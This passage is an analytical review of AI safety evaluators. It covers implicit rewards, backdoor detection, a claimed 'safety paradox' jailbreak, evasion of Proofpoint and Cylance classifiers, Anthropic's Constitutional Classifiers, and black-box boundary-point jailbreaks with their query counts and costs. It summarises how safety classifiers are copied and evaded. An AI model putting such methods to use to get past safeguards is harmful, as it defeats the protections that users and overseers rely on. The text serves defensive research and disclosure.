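$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

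The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms of its definition gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. This leaves the implicit reward, which is the log probability of an answer under the aligned model minus its log probability under the base model. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any fine-tuned model, whether or not the developer used a reward model. Real training stops short of the exact solution, so the implicit reward describes how the finished model behaves, which may differ from what its developer rewarded.

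Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.3 and gives a particular harmful reply with probability 0.2. After alignment, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01. With $\beta=1$, the refusal has an implicit reward of log(0.9/0.3) = 1.1 and the harmful reply has log(0.01/0.2) = −3.0. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this gap of about 4.1 into a 98 per cent chance of preferring the refusal. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the implicit reward was higher for safe replies than for harmful ones in several families of open models. They also showed that attackers can turn it against safety when both the base and the aligned model are open.

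The implicit reward depends heavily on wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary reward models built from the same language models and trained on the same data. The implicit reward ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the ordinary models did, but it did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the exact words, so raising it for one answer can leave it unchanged, or lower it, for another answer that means the same.

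### The gap as a diagnostic

Xie and colleagues use the gap between a harmless answer $y^+$ and a harmful one $y^-$ to measure how well alignment has worked on a given prompt:

$$\Delta(x)=\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

A gap close to or below zero means that the implicit reward is *misspecified* there, because it fails to favour the better answer. The model may still be more likely to refuse than to give the harmful answer. If alignment raised the probability of a refusal from 0.3 to 0.5 and that of a harmful reply from 0.001 to 0.01, the gap would be about −1.8, but the model would still be 50 times as likely to refuse.

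The measure was tested on five models with planted backdoors, like those in the contest to find secret strings. For each prompt, the harmless answer was the model's normal reply, and the harmful answer was its reply when the planted string was added to the prompt. The gap was negative on about 20 per cent of prompts without any string, about 40 per cent with strings planted in the other models, and nearly 99 per cent with the model's own string.

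Xie and colleagues therefore had a clear signal for recognising a backdoor string, but their test favoured the method. The harmful answers came from the model's own output with the right string, so the model was bound to assign them a high probability when that string was present. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor would have to get harmful answers from elsewhere. The gap, like the contest's reward model, may be more useful for checking a guessed string than for finding one.

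The gap can also guide automated red-teaming. An earlier system, AdvPrompter, is guided by the probability that the aligned model gives a harmful reply. Xie and colleagues trained a similar system to lower the gap instead. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on held-out requests.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | Guided by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 19.5% | 48.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 33.4% | 49.0% |
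| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 54.3% | 88.5% |

The gap seems to have helped a good deal, although the AdvPrompter figures come from an earlier paper and the two systems may differ in other ways. On Llama 2, the improvement was about five successes instead of one. The method needs the target model's probabilities for chosen answers and full access to a reference model, which outsiders mostly have for open models.

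### Neurons that track expected success

The implicit reward requires two models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a value estimate inside a single model. They trained a small network (a *probe*) to read the activity of one hidden layer and predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe learned much as a critic does, by making successive predictions consistent with one another and with the final result. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important. Its predictions hardly got worse even when it read fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's neurons. They call these remaining neurons *value neurons*.

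These predictions were only moderately good before the model started its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, they had a 67 per cent chance of scoring a question that the model went on to answer correctly above one that it got wrong. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and using the length of the question gave 62. By the end of the answer, the figure was mostly above 80 per cent.

Switching off the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers tested. Switching off random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. Factual recall hardly changed in the one layer where the researchers tested it.

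The model evidently needs these neurons for reasoning, but not necessarily because they carry a value estimate. A neuron that helps with the calculation would also predict success. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and warn that some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activity. Removing such neurons might damage the model whatever they represent.

A second group of neurons tracks how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3 per cent when a probe trained on this signal was used to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, 66.1 per cent when the choice was random, and 63.5 per cent when it was based on the implicit reward. Reading the neurons' signal requires white-box access.

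These neurons relate to whether an answer is correct rather than whether it is safe. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as two different directions in their internal activity. A model can therefore recognise harm and still comply. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction made a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

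### The claimed safety paradox

Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Paradox* that a model's ability to recognise harm, which developers usually regard as a safeguard, is also a weakness. They claim that models with better judgement are easier to exploit, and tested this with a single-request attack that tries to use the model's own judgement.

Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's reply to a certain request is harmful. Suppose the model flags harmful replies as unsafe with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and harmless ones with probability FPR (the false positive rate), and let $J=\text{TPR}/\text{FPR}$. The probability $B$ that a flagged reply really is harmful satisfies

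$$\frac{B}{1-B}=J\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful. A model that flags 90 per cent of the harmful replies and 5 per cent of the harmless ones flags 90 harmful and 495 harmless replies, so $B$ is 90/585, or 15 per cent. If it flags only 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, $B$ rises to 65 per cent. Hoang and colleagues treat $B$ as the success rate of their attack, which implies that a model with perfect judgement would be the easiest to exploit.

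The measure of judgement was a model's accuracy in telling harmful from harmless requests in a set of 596. Across 30 open models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with the attack's success rate on 520 harmful requests, and 0.83 on a second set of harmful requests. The attack usually succeeded on recent Qwen and Gemma models, which had high accuracy, and almost never on older and smaller models with low accuracy, such as the Llama 2 family.

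To test for cause and effect, the researchers used GRPO to further train four models to judge whether replies were harmful. One version of each model earned rewards for correct judgements, and the other earned random rewards. Each cell gives judgement accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Rewarded for correct judgements | Rewarded at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 66.6 / 52.3 | 67.1 / 57.1 | 65.4 / 48.9 |
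| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.5 / 82.8 | 67.0 / 84.6 | 63.3 / 81.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74.3 / 19.6 | 81.5 / 31.2 | 70.6 / 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 / 81.1 | 81.9 / 90.3 | 71.0 / 24.4 |

All eight changes are in the predicted direction, but most are small. With 520 requests, a change of 1 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. The two Qwen models that learned from correct rewards judged only about three more requests correctly, which is too few to show that their judgement had improved. The clear changes are the increases for Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.1's drop from 81.1 to 24.4 per cent.

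Part of that collapse may have another cause, because the version of Llama 3.1 with random rewards also complied with fewer direct requests, 1.2 per cent instead of 2.9. According to the identity, this alone would reduce $B$ from 81 to 64 per cent with no change in judgement. Random rewards may also have changed how the model handles evaluation tasks in general. A control model with random rewards on an unrelated judging task would have helped to separate this general effect from a change in safety judgement.

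### General ability as another explanation

More capable models are better at judging harm and at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Judgement and vulnerability could therefore be correlated even if judgement had no effect on vulnerability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models judged whether AI agents had acted unsafely, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the models' performance and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

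Ability could explain the whole correlation of 0.80 only if its correlations with judgement and with attack success multiplied to 0.80, for example if each were about 0.9. The figure of 0.71 comes from other models and another judging task, but it suggests that general knowledge explains only part of the pattern. Skill at following instructions, which MMLU does not measure, may explain more.

Comparisons across models can also mislead when the sample is small or the models are closely related. In the first seven models that Wang and colleagues compared, those better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognition and safe conduct. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Hoang and colleagues used 30 models, a much better sample than seven, but drew them from only a few families, whose members share training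 methods.

The training experiments are better evidence against this objection because they hardly changed general ability. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed within a point of their original values. But differences in judgement between models predict little here about how easy they are to exploit. Falcon3 judged much better than Qwen2.5 and was far harder to exploit.

### Can a request impose the condition?

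The identity is correct, but it describes replies that the model has already written and flagged. Similarly, a better smoke alarm raises the share of alarms that come from real fires without causing any fires. The identity would predict the attack's success only if a request made the model draw its reply from the ones it would flag, in the proportions in which it normally writes them.

There is no general reason to expect this. A language model writes one token at a time, but the condition applies to the finished reply. Sampling correctly would require computing, at each token, how likely every possible continuation is to end in a flagged reply. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes sampling problems of this kind as intractable and trains models to approximate the answer.

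In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how far prompting falls short of reproducing a model's own rare behaviours. They collected a billion replies from a small Qwen model and picked out those that showed certain rare behaviours, such as using a swear word, which gave them exact samples from the conditional distribution. They then compared these samples with replies to prompts that encouraged the behaviour. Prompting often produced the behaviour, but the replies were very unlike those the model would have written unprompted. In one example, the KL divergence was about 25 for the best prompt, compared with about 4 after training on genuine examples. For one seriously harmful behaviour, a direct instruction produced it in fewer than 10 per cent of replies.

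Another reason for doubt is a proof by Razin and colleagues that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without becoming able to produce the right ones. In their experiment, a model learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3 per cent of the time, yet the model never produced a valid route. Harmful text is usually much easier to write than such a route, so this result does not show that the attack should fail.

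The attack's results fit the identity poorly. GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, complied with none of 520 direct requests, so its true rate of complying with them is probably below 0.6 per cent. The matching version of the attack succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time. Even if the direct rate were 0.6 per cent, $J$ would have to be about 13,000, so the model could flag at most one harmless reply in 13,000. Nobody has measured how often GPT-5 Chat flags harmless replies, but a simpler explanation is that the attack's request itself makes the model more willing to comply. That would change $p$, which the argument holds fixed.

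Hoang and colleagues also tested parts of the attack separately. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, a part unrelated to judgement succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time by itself. On GPT-5, removing a part meant to engage the model's judgement raised the success rate from 33.7 to 60.6 per cent, but on GPT-4o the same change reduced it from 78.7 to 1.0 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that such interactions can outweigh the effect they set out to exploit.

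The attack can still produce harmful replies, even if they aren't faithful samples from any distribution. But without the identity, there is no proof that better judgement must make models easier to exploit, and the evidence for the paradox consists of the correlation and a few training runs.

### Models that act on their judgement

The full attack succeeded in 33.7 per cent of attempts against GPT-5, 78.7 per cent against the older GPT-4o, and more than 98 per cent against Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2. The correlation covers only open models, so GPT-5's judgement has no comparable figure, but that judgement is unlikely to be worse than theirs. If judgement alone determined vulnerability, GPT-5 should have been among the easiest to exploit.

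On OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, the attack's success rate fell from 98.7 per cent without reasoning to 0.2 per cent with the most reasoning. Hoang and colleagues attribute this drop to *deliberative alignment*, a training method that teaches a model to recall safety rules and reason about them before it answers. Reasoning alone was not a reliable defence. GPT-5 did worse with more reasoning, with an attack success rate of around 50 per cent, and switching reasoning on raised the rate for Qwen 3.6 35B from 43.5 to 95.2 per cent. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

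How a model uses its judgement may therefore matter more than how good the judgement is. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models often recognise harmful content while writing it, even when they did not recognise the request as harmful. By then the signal comes too late to stop the reply. The researchers trained two models so that signs of harm and the tendency to refuse became active together, both when reading a request and when writing an answer. The average success rate of four kinds of attack fell by a factor of 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. The models refused no more harmless requests than before and remained about as helpful. Hoang and colleagues' attack was not among the four, so it is unknown whether this training would stop it.

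Making a model's judgement worse would sacrifice the defences that rely on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a model's internal safety signal to halt a harmful answer partway through. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a detector based on the internal harmfulness signal matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier. Poorer judgement would also make a model less useful as a judge in systems such as ARES. The Llama 3.1 model that became much harder to exploit made about 50 more mistakes than the original on the 596 test requests.

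## Safety classifiers whose scores or weights became public

When a separate classifier makes the safety judgement, its developer can choose who sees the scores and weights. Security companies faced this choice before chatbot developers did, because spam and malware filters are also learned classifiers that people try to evade. In 2019 researchers showed that two of these products exposed too much information.

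### An email filter that sent out its scores

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. One of its spam detectors, MLX, gives each message a numerical score. The software wrote such scores into the message's header, the technical information that travels with an email, where outsiders could collect them. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the US government's public record of the flaw, an attacker could use the scores to build a copy of the classifier and learn from it how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, credits the finding to researchers at Silent Break Security and records that they got malicious emails past the live system, for which they did not need the classifier's weights.

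Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw as minor, at 3.7 out of 10 for severity. MLX dealt only with spam, not viruses, and the product did not block messages on this score alone. Most customers also used a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a copy would soon be out of date. Proofpoint doesn't deny that outsiders could copy MLX, and it gives no success rate for the attack.

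Proofpoint recommended a setting that stops scored messages from going back to outside senders, and described removing the scores from emails altogether as optional. Emails carried the scores so that customers' other software could read them, and Proofpoint said removing them would not make the filter less effective.

### A malware detector that customers could take apart

Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to score files from −1000 (certainly malicious) to +1000 (certainly safe). The network ran on the customer's own computer, so anyone who installed the product also had the model. The model was encrypted, but the security company Skylight Cyber ran it separately and examined which features it relied on. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that the model gave great weight to features that are easy to fake. One simple alteration made most malicious files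 look safe without stopping the malware from working. The score of a well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to 999.

The accounts differ on how often this worked. Skylight Cyber reported success with all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and "close to 90%" of a larger sample of 384, though SecurityWeek gave the second figure as over 83 per cent. In Cylance's own tests, the attack worked only 50 per cent of the time. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) points out that an attacker would need little effort, whichever rate is right. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the researchers, who said they were not AI experts, needed about a week for the whole project, including the write-up. They did not warn the vendor first, because they didn't regard the weakness as a software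 vulnerability.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but disputed Skylight Cyber's description of it as a universal bypass, a term the MITRE ATLAS entry still uses. The company said the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. It corrected the scoring on its own servers within three days of publication and later released an update for customers' computers. The update made the software check files for tampering, made the model rely less on any one group of features, and removed the features that were easiest to fake.

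The company considered the matter closed, but in September Skylight Cyber said the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use the remaining features to deceive the classifier, because neural networks in other fields had proved easy to deceive in similar ways.

Silent Break Security had only the filter's scores and had to infer what affected them. Skylight Cyber could inspect the model itself to learn where to search, and it used the scores to confirm that a change had worked. An attack can also succeed with only partial knowledge of the model. MITRE ATLAS describes a 2021 test in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their company's malware detectors. They knew which features it used but could not see its weights, and most of their altered files escaped detection.

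All three were exercises by researchers. The catalogue also contains a real attack, which Norton's researchers found in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The attackers had altered company logos, which fooled the model that detects imitations of known brands. Other parts of the detector still flagged the pages. This supports Proofpoint's argument that a weakness in one scoring engine matters less when several engines check each message, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

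### What a score adds to a verdict

Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores 50 or more, and a spammer's message scores 95. The spammer can think of 20 changes. Five would each lower the score by 10 points and the other 15 would each raise it by 10, but the spammer doesn't know which are which.

If the filter returns its scores, the spammer can try each change once, keep the five that helped and get the message through with a score of 45. If it returns only its verdict, all 20 attempts come back as "blocked", and so does every combination except the one with exactly those five changes. There are about a million combinations ($2^{20}$), so guessing would take around half a million attempts on average. Changes to a real message interact, so neither search would be this simple, but scores would still show the spammer which changes helped.

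A score also gives an attacker more information per attempt than a verdict does. A verdict carries at most one bit, and far less when the answer is nearly always the same. If the filter blocks 999 attempts in 1,000, the average verdict carries about 0.01 bits. A whole-number score between −1000 and 1000 can carry up to 11 bits.

Scores also make a filter easier to copy. If the score were a weighted sum of 100 features, an attacker could work out the whole formula from 101 suitable messages and their scores. A verdict without a score would show only which side of the threshold the sum fell on.

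MITRE ATLAS lists ways to make outputs less useful to attackers, such as giving less precise numbers. If the filter in the example rounded its scores to the nearest 50, the original message and all 20 altered versions would show a score of 100. The displayed score would drop only if the spammer combined three helpful changes, and about one in a hundred sets of three changes would lower it. Rounding would therefore slow the spammer's search but not stop it.

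### Classifiers that anyone can download

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are safety classifiers for language models, and their weights are public. A company can run one on its own computers without sending users' messages elsewhere, and can adapt it to its own rules. Researchers can test it without asking permission. An attacker can do all of this too, using gradients as well as scores, and the developer cannot detect the attempts.

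Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public classifiers from Meta, Google, Alibaba and three other developers on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, judging 85.3 per cent of the prompts correctly, but it got 91.0 per cent right on prompts from public test sets and only 33.8 per cent on new ones. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the prompts were new, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on the public ones.

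All ten classifiers did worse on the new prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the classifiers' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder. In either case, a developer who chose a filter by its published accuracy would greatly overestimate how well it handles new prompts. Two of the classifiers, which are themselves language models, responded to some prompts by writing harmful content instead of blocking it.

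None of this shows that publishing the weights made the classifiers weaker. A private classifier might do just as badly on new prompts, and outsiders would find its performance harder to measure.

### Anthropic's private classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has kept its main safety classifiers private. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because language models generate their training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the rules but omits certain details "to preserve system security". That reason covers only the omitted details, not the decision to keep the weights private. Publishing the weights would also give away a version of Claude, because Anthropic makes the classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models.

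The first system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. The second has a value head, as KataGo does, which is in effect a safety critic for text. After each token, the value head estimates from the unfinished answer how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user sees the answer stop but doesn't see the estimates.

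Anthropic tested a prototype safety classifier by inviting 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It offered rewards of up to $15,000. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success was due to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

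The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic reports that a more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests and increased computation by 23.7 per cent. A bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the next generation. Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless by themselves, so the new *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the question. To save computation, the final system first uses a probe that reads Claude's internal activations. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier checks it too, and the system combines their scores:

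$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to the larger classifier, and the system refused 0.05 per cent. On past jailbreak attempts, the errors of the probe and the larger classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so the combination caught more than either alone. An attacker who obtained the larger classifier would still have to get past the probe, which depends on Claude's own activations.

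The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% |
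| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find about four vulnerabilities, with a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and bounties changed between rounds.

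The red-teamers' skill also matters. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a jailbreak. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and still said that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. The models came back with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a good result against a known attack, but KataGo's defences also did well against the original adversary and then lost to retrained adversaries.

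### Breaking a private classifier with verdicts alone

An attacker can usually see only whether a private classifier blocked a request, which defeats most automated searches. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, describes an automated attack that needs only that information. The attack worked against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

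The institute scored the answers by how many important technical details they contained. On new harmful questions, the average score against Anthropic's system rose from 0 to 25.5 per cent, and to 68 per cent with better prompting of the model behind the classifier. The average score against OpenAI's system reached 75.6 per cent. UK AISI does not name the version of Anthropic's classifier, so the results can't be compared directly with those in the table.

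The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. According to NIST, evading an ordinary classifier typically takes under a thousand, so these systems made the search hundreds of times longer. The queries cost only about $330 and $210 respectively, so the price would not deter attackers. Detection might deter them, because the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and an ordinary account that kept triggering the classifier would probably be closed long before the search ended. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

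Keeping the scores private therefore forces an attacker to leave a long record of blocked requests. An attacker who had downloaded the classifier could run the same 660,000 queries without leaving any record. This advantage of private classifiers depends on someone watching the traffic, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts.

An attacker might also try to run the search on a copy of a private classifier. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) shows that outsiders can build copies of private safeguards, including ChatGPT's, that predict the originals' decisions well. In the best test, a copy had a 96 per cent chance of ranking a prompt that ChatGPT would block above one that it would allow. The same copy missed 27 per cent of the prompts that ChatGPT blocked. These figures don't show how often an attack developed on the copy would work on ChatGPT, because a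 copy can agree with the original on most test prompts and still have different weaknesses.

### Do weaknesses in open classifiers carry over to private ones?

If attacks developed on one classifier also work on others, keeping a classifier private gives much less protection. This happened in Go, where programs with secret code lost to an attack discovered on KataGo. The direct test would be to develop attacks on an open classifier such as Llama Guard and try them on a private one such as Anthropic's. No such test seems to have been published, though a small one in a longer paper would be easy to miss. The closest evidence comes from attacks transferred between open classifiers and from attacks that were not developed on a classifier.

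*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested attacks on four open image classifiers. The attacks altered safe images so that a classifier would flag them as unsafe. They succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time on the classifier they were designed for, but only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time on the others. The classifiers process images with different networks, and each attack exploited the details of one network. The attacks were also not meant to work on other classifiers, because in the paper's scenario a company sabotages a competitor's filter and wants its own to keep working. An attack designed to fool several classifiers at once might succeed much more often.

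*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested whether attacks that succeeded on four small open text classifiers also worked on Llama Guard 2. With a collection of rude comments, only 1.8 to 3.1 per cent did. Llama Guard's rules don't cover ordinary rudeness, and it flagged only about 6.5 per cent of the toxic comments before the attacks, so there were few correct detections to reverse. With hate speech, which Llama Guard is meant to catch, 8 to 15 per cent of all the successful attacks carried over, and 31 to 42 per cent of those on toxic text. The second range matters more for safety, because it counts harmful text that Llama Guard caught before the attack and missed afterwards.

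*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) is the only one of these studies to include private classifiers. The study used an open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate adversarial prompts and tested them on Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two OpenAI moderation services. On average, about 82 per cent got through. One of OpenAI's private services let through more than any other classifier tested.

The attackers hadn't fitted these prompts to any of the four classifiers, so the high rate suggests that open and private classifiers miss some of the same harmful requests. An attack fitted closely to one network, like those on the image classifiers, is probably much less likely to work on another. OpenAI has both kinds of classifier, so it could test this fairly easily by developing attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard and counting how many also get past the private classifier that protects its chatbot.

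## How developers can weigh giving access to an evaluator

A company can publish some evaluators and keep others private, as OpenAI does with two safety classifiers. It can also allow different levels of access to a single evaluator. For example, it could keep the weights private, show customers a rough score, let auditors run the network on company computers, and use the network to train a language model on millions of answers. The benefits of access, and the damage it could allow, would differ among the public, customers, auditors and the model being trained.

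### The defender's advantage

Publishing a stronger attack risks helping attackers. Casper and colleagues, who ran the football experiments, replied that an attack that needs access to a system's internals mostly helps the system's developers, because outsiders usually don't have that access. They also pointed out that outsiders may get only a limited number of trials, since the developer controls the interface to a deployed system.

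The best-informed football adversaries needed only a tenth as much training to play as well as the uninformed one. An attacker with their own copy of the game could make up most of that difference by training for longer, but an attacker allowed only a limited number of trials through a company's interface could not. Internal access therefore gives developers the biggest lead when outsiders can reach the system only through the company's interface.

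Attackers who lack an evaluator's access can make up for it in several ways. An open release gives them the whole system, and the licences of some open-source components require companies to publish what they build with them. Theft also gives them the whole system, possibly without the developer noticing. If the scores are visible, attackers can use them to train a copy, as researchers did with a spam filter in 2019. Casper and colleagues suggested attacks through a learned copy of the target as future work. Attackers can also look for weaknesses in a similar public system. An attack discovered on KataGo, for example, also beat Go programs whose code was secret. Theft is the worst of these for a private system, because a trained copy or a related system shares only some of its weaknesses.

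The developer also has to use its access and repair what it finds. Suppose a system has ten serious weaknesses and an attacker without internal access has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. The attacker then has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer repairs eight of the ten, the chance falls to 19 per cent. If the repairs stop only the exact attacks that the developer tried, as some of KataGo's repairs did, the chance stays close to 65 per cent.

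### Openness and secrecy

The case for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People who favour open evaluators similarly argue that keeping an evaluator private does not remove its flaws, and that a developer's own staff may overlook situations they left out of the training data. Access to the networks allowed outsiders to discover the cyclic attack on KataGo, and allowed an outsider to show how badly ten public safety classifiers did on new prompts. Secrecy also tends to fail all at once. Someone who steals a private classifier can study a network that no outsider has tested, while the developer may have built everything else assuming that nobody would ever see it.

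Those who favour secrecy answer that a learned evaluator, unlike a cipher, has no short key to keep secret. Designers can publish a cipher because users need to hide only the key, perhaps 128 random bits, which they can replace in a moment. An evaluator's weaknesses lie in its millions or billions of weights, and anyone who has those weights can search for the weaknesses in private for as long as they like. Replacing the evaluator means training another, which may learn the same weaknesses from the same data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a broader reason for withholding safety information, which is that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Withholding information for commercial reasons protects the company, not its users, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason lies behind a particular secret.

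Replacing an evaluator with a newly trained one probably defeats attacks that exploit the details of one network, but does much less against those that exploit a gap in the training data. Attacks on three large reward models hardly carried over from one to another, so switching to a model with a different origin would probably stop many existing attacks. But KataGo's networks kept misjudging rings of stones after years of further training, and a transformer trained from scratch had the same weakness.

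Before publishing an evaluator, a developer should ask what attackers already have. If a robot's policy is public and attackers can see its rewards, publishing its critic adds little, because they can train another from 10,000 recorded steps. Publishing the weights of a filter that guards a private language model helps attackers more, because they can then practise against it unseen. A developer who waits can still publish later, but publishing can't be undone. That favours waiting in doubtful cases, though outsiders will then find the flaws later.

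### Customers who want scores

Customers have good uses for scores. The operator of a children's website may want to block messages that a hospital should let through, and a moderator with 500 flagged messages will want to read the worst first. Few customers intend an attack, but their scores may reach other people, as happened with the spam filter.

The developer could return only the verdict and let each customer choose the threshold. The operator of the children's website could then be as strict as it wants, but a customer who can move the threshold freely can work out the exact score of any message. If scores are whole numbers from −1000 to 1000, this takes 11 verdicts, because each verdict halves the remaining range. The developer would have to limit how often customers can change the threshold.

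The moderator needs to know what to review first, and broad bands such as low, medium and high may be enough for that. If staff need exact numbers, the developer can put the numbers behind a login and watch for accounts that check long runs of nearly identical messages.

### Outside auditors

Auditors are easier to trust with an evaluator than the public is, because the developer knows who they are, can bind them by contract and can keep the weights on its own machines. In a paper on audits, Casper and colleagues explain that auditors need more than the system's ordinary behaviour because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so black-box auditors must guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. At the start of 2024, the known outside audits of leading private models had relied on black-box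 access and limited documentation.

Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call *de facto white-box access*. Auditors can run any calculation they like on the system, including gradient-based attacks and further training, but cannot copy its weights. A secure interface or a supervised room can enforce this. Auditors also need the training data, code, documentation and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. For example, a reward model's gradients might show that headings raise the score, but only the training data would show whether people had preferred the headings or long answers that happened to contain them.

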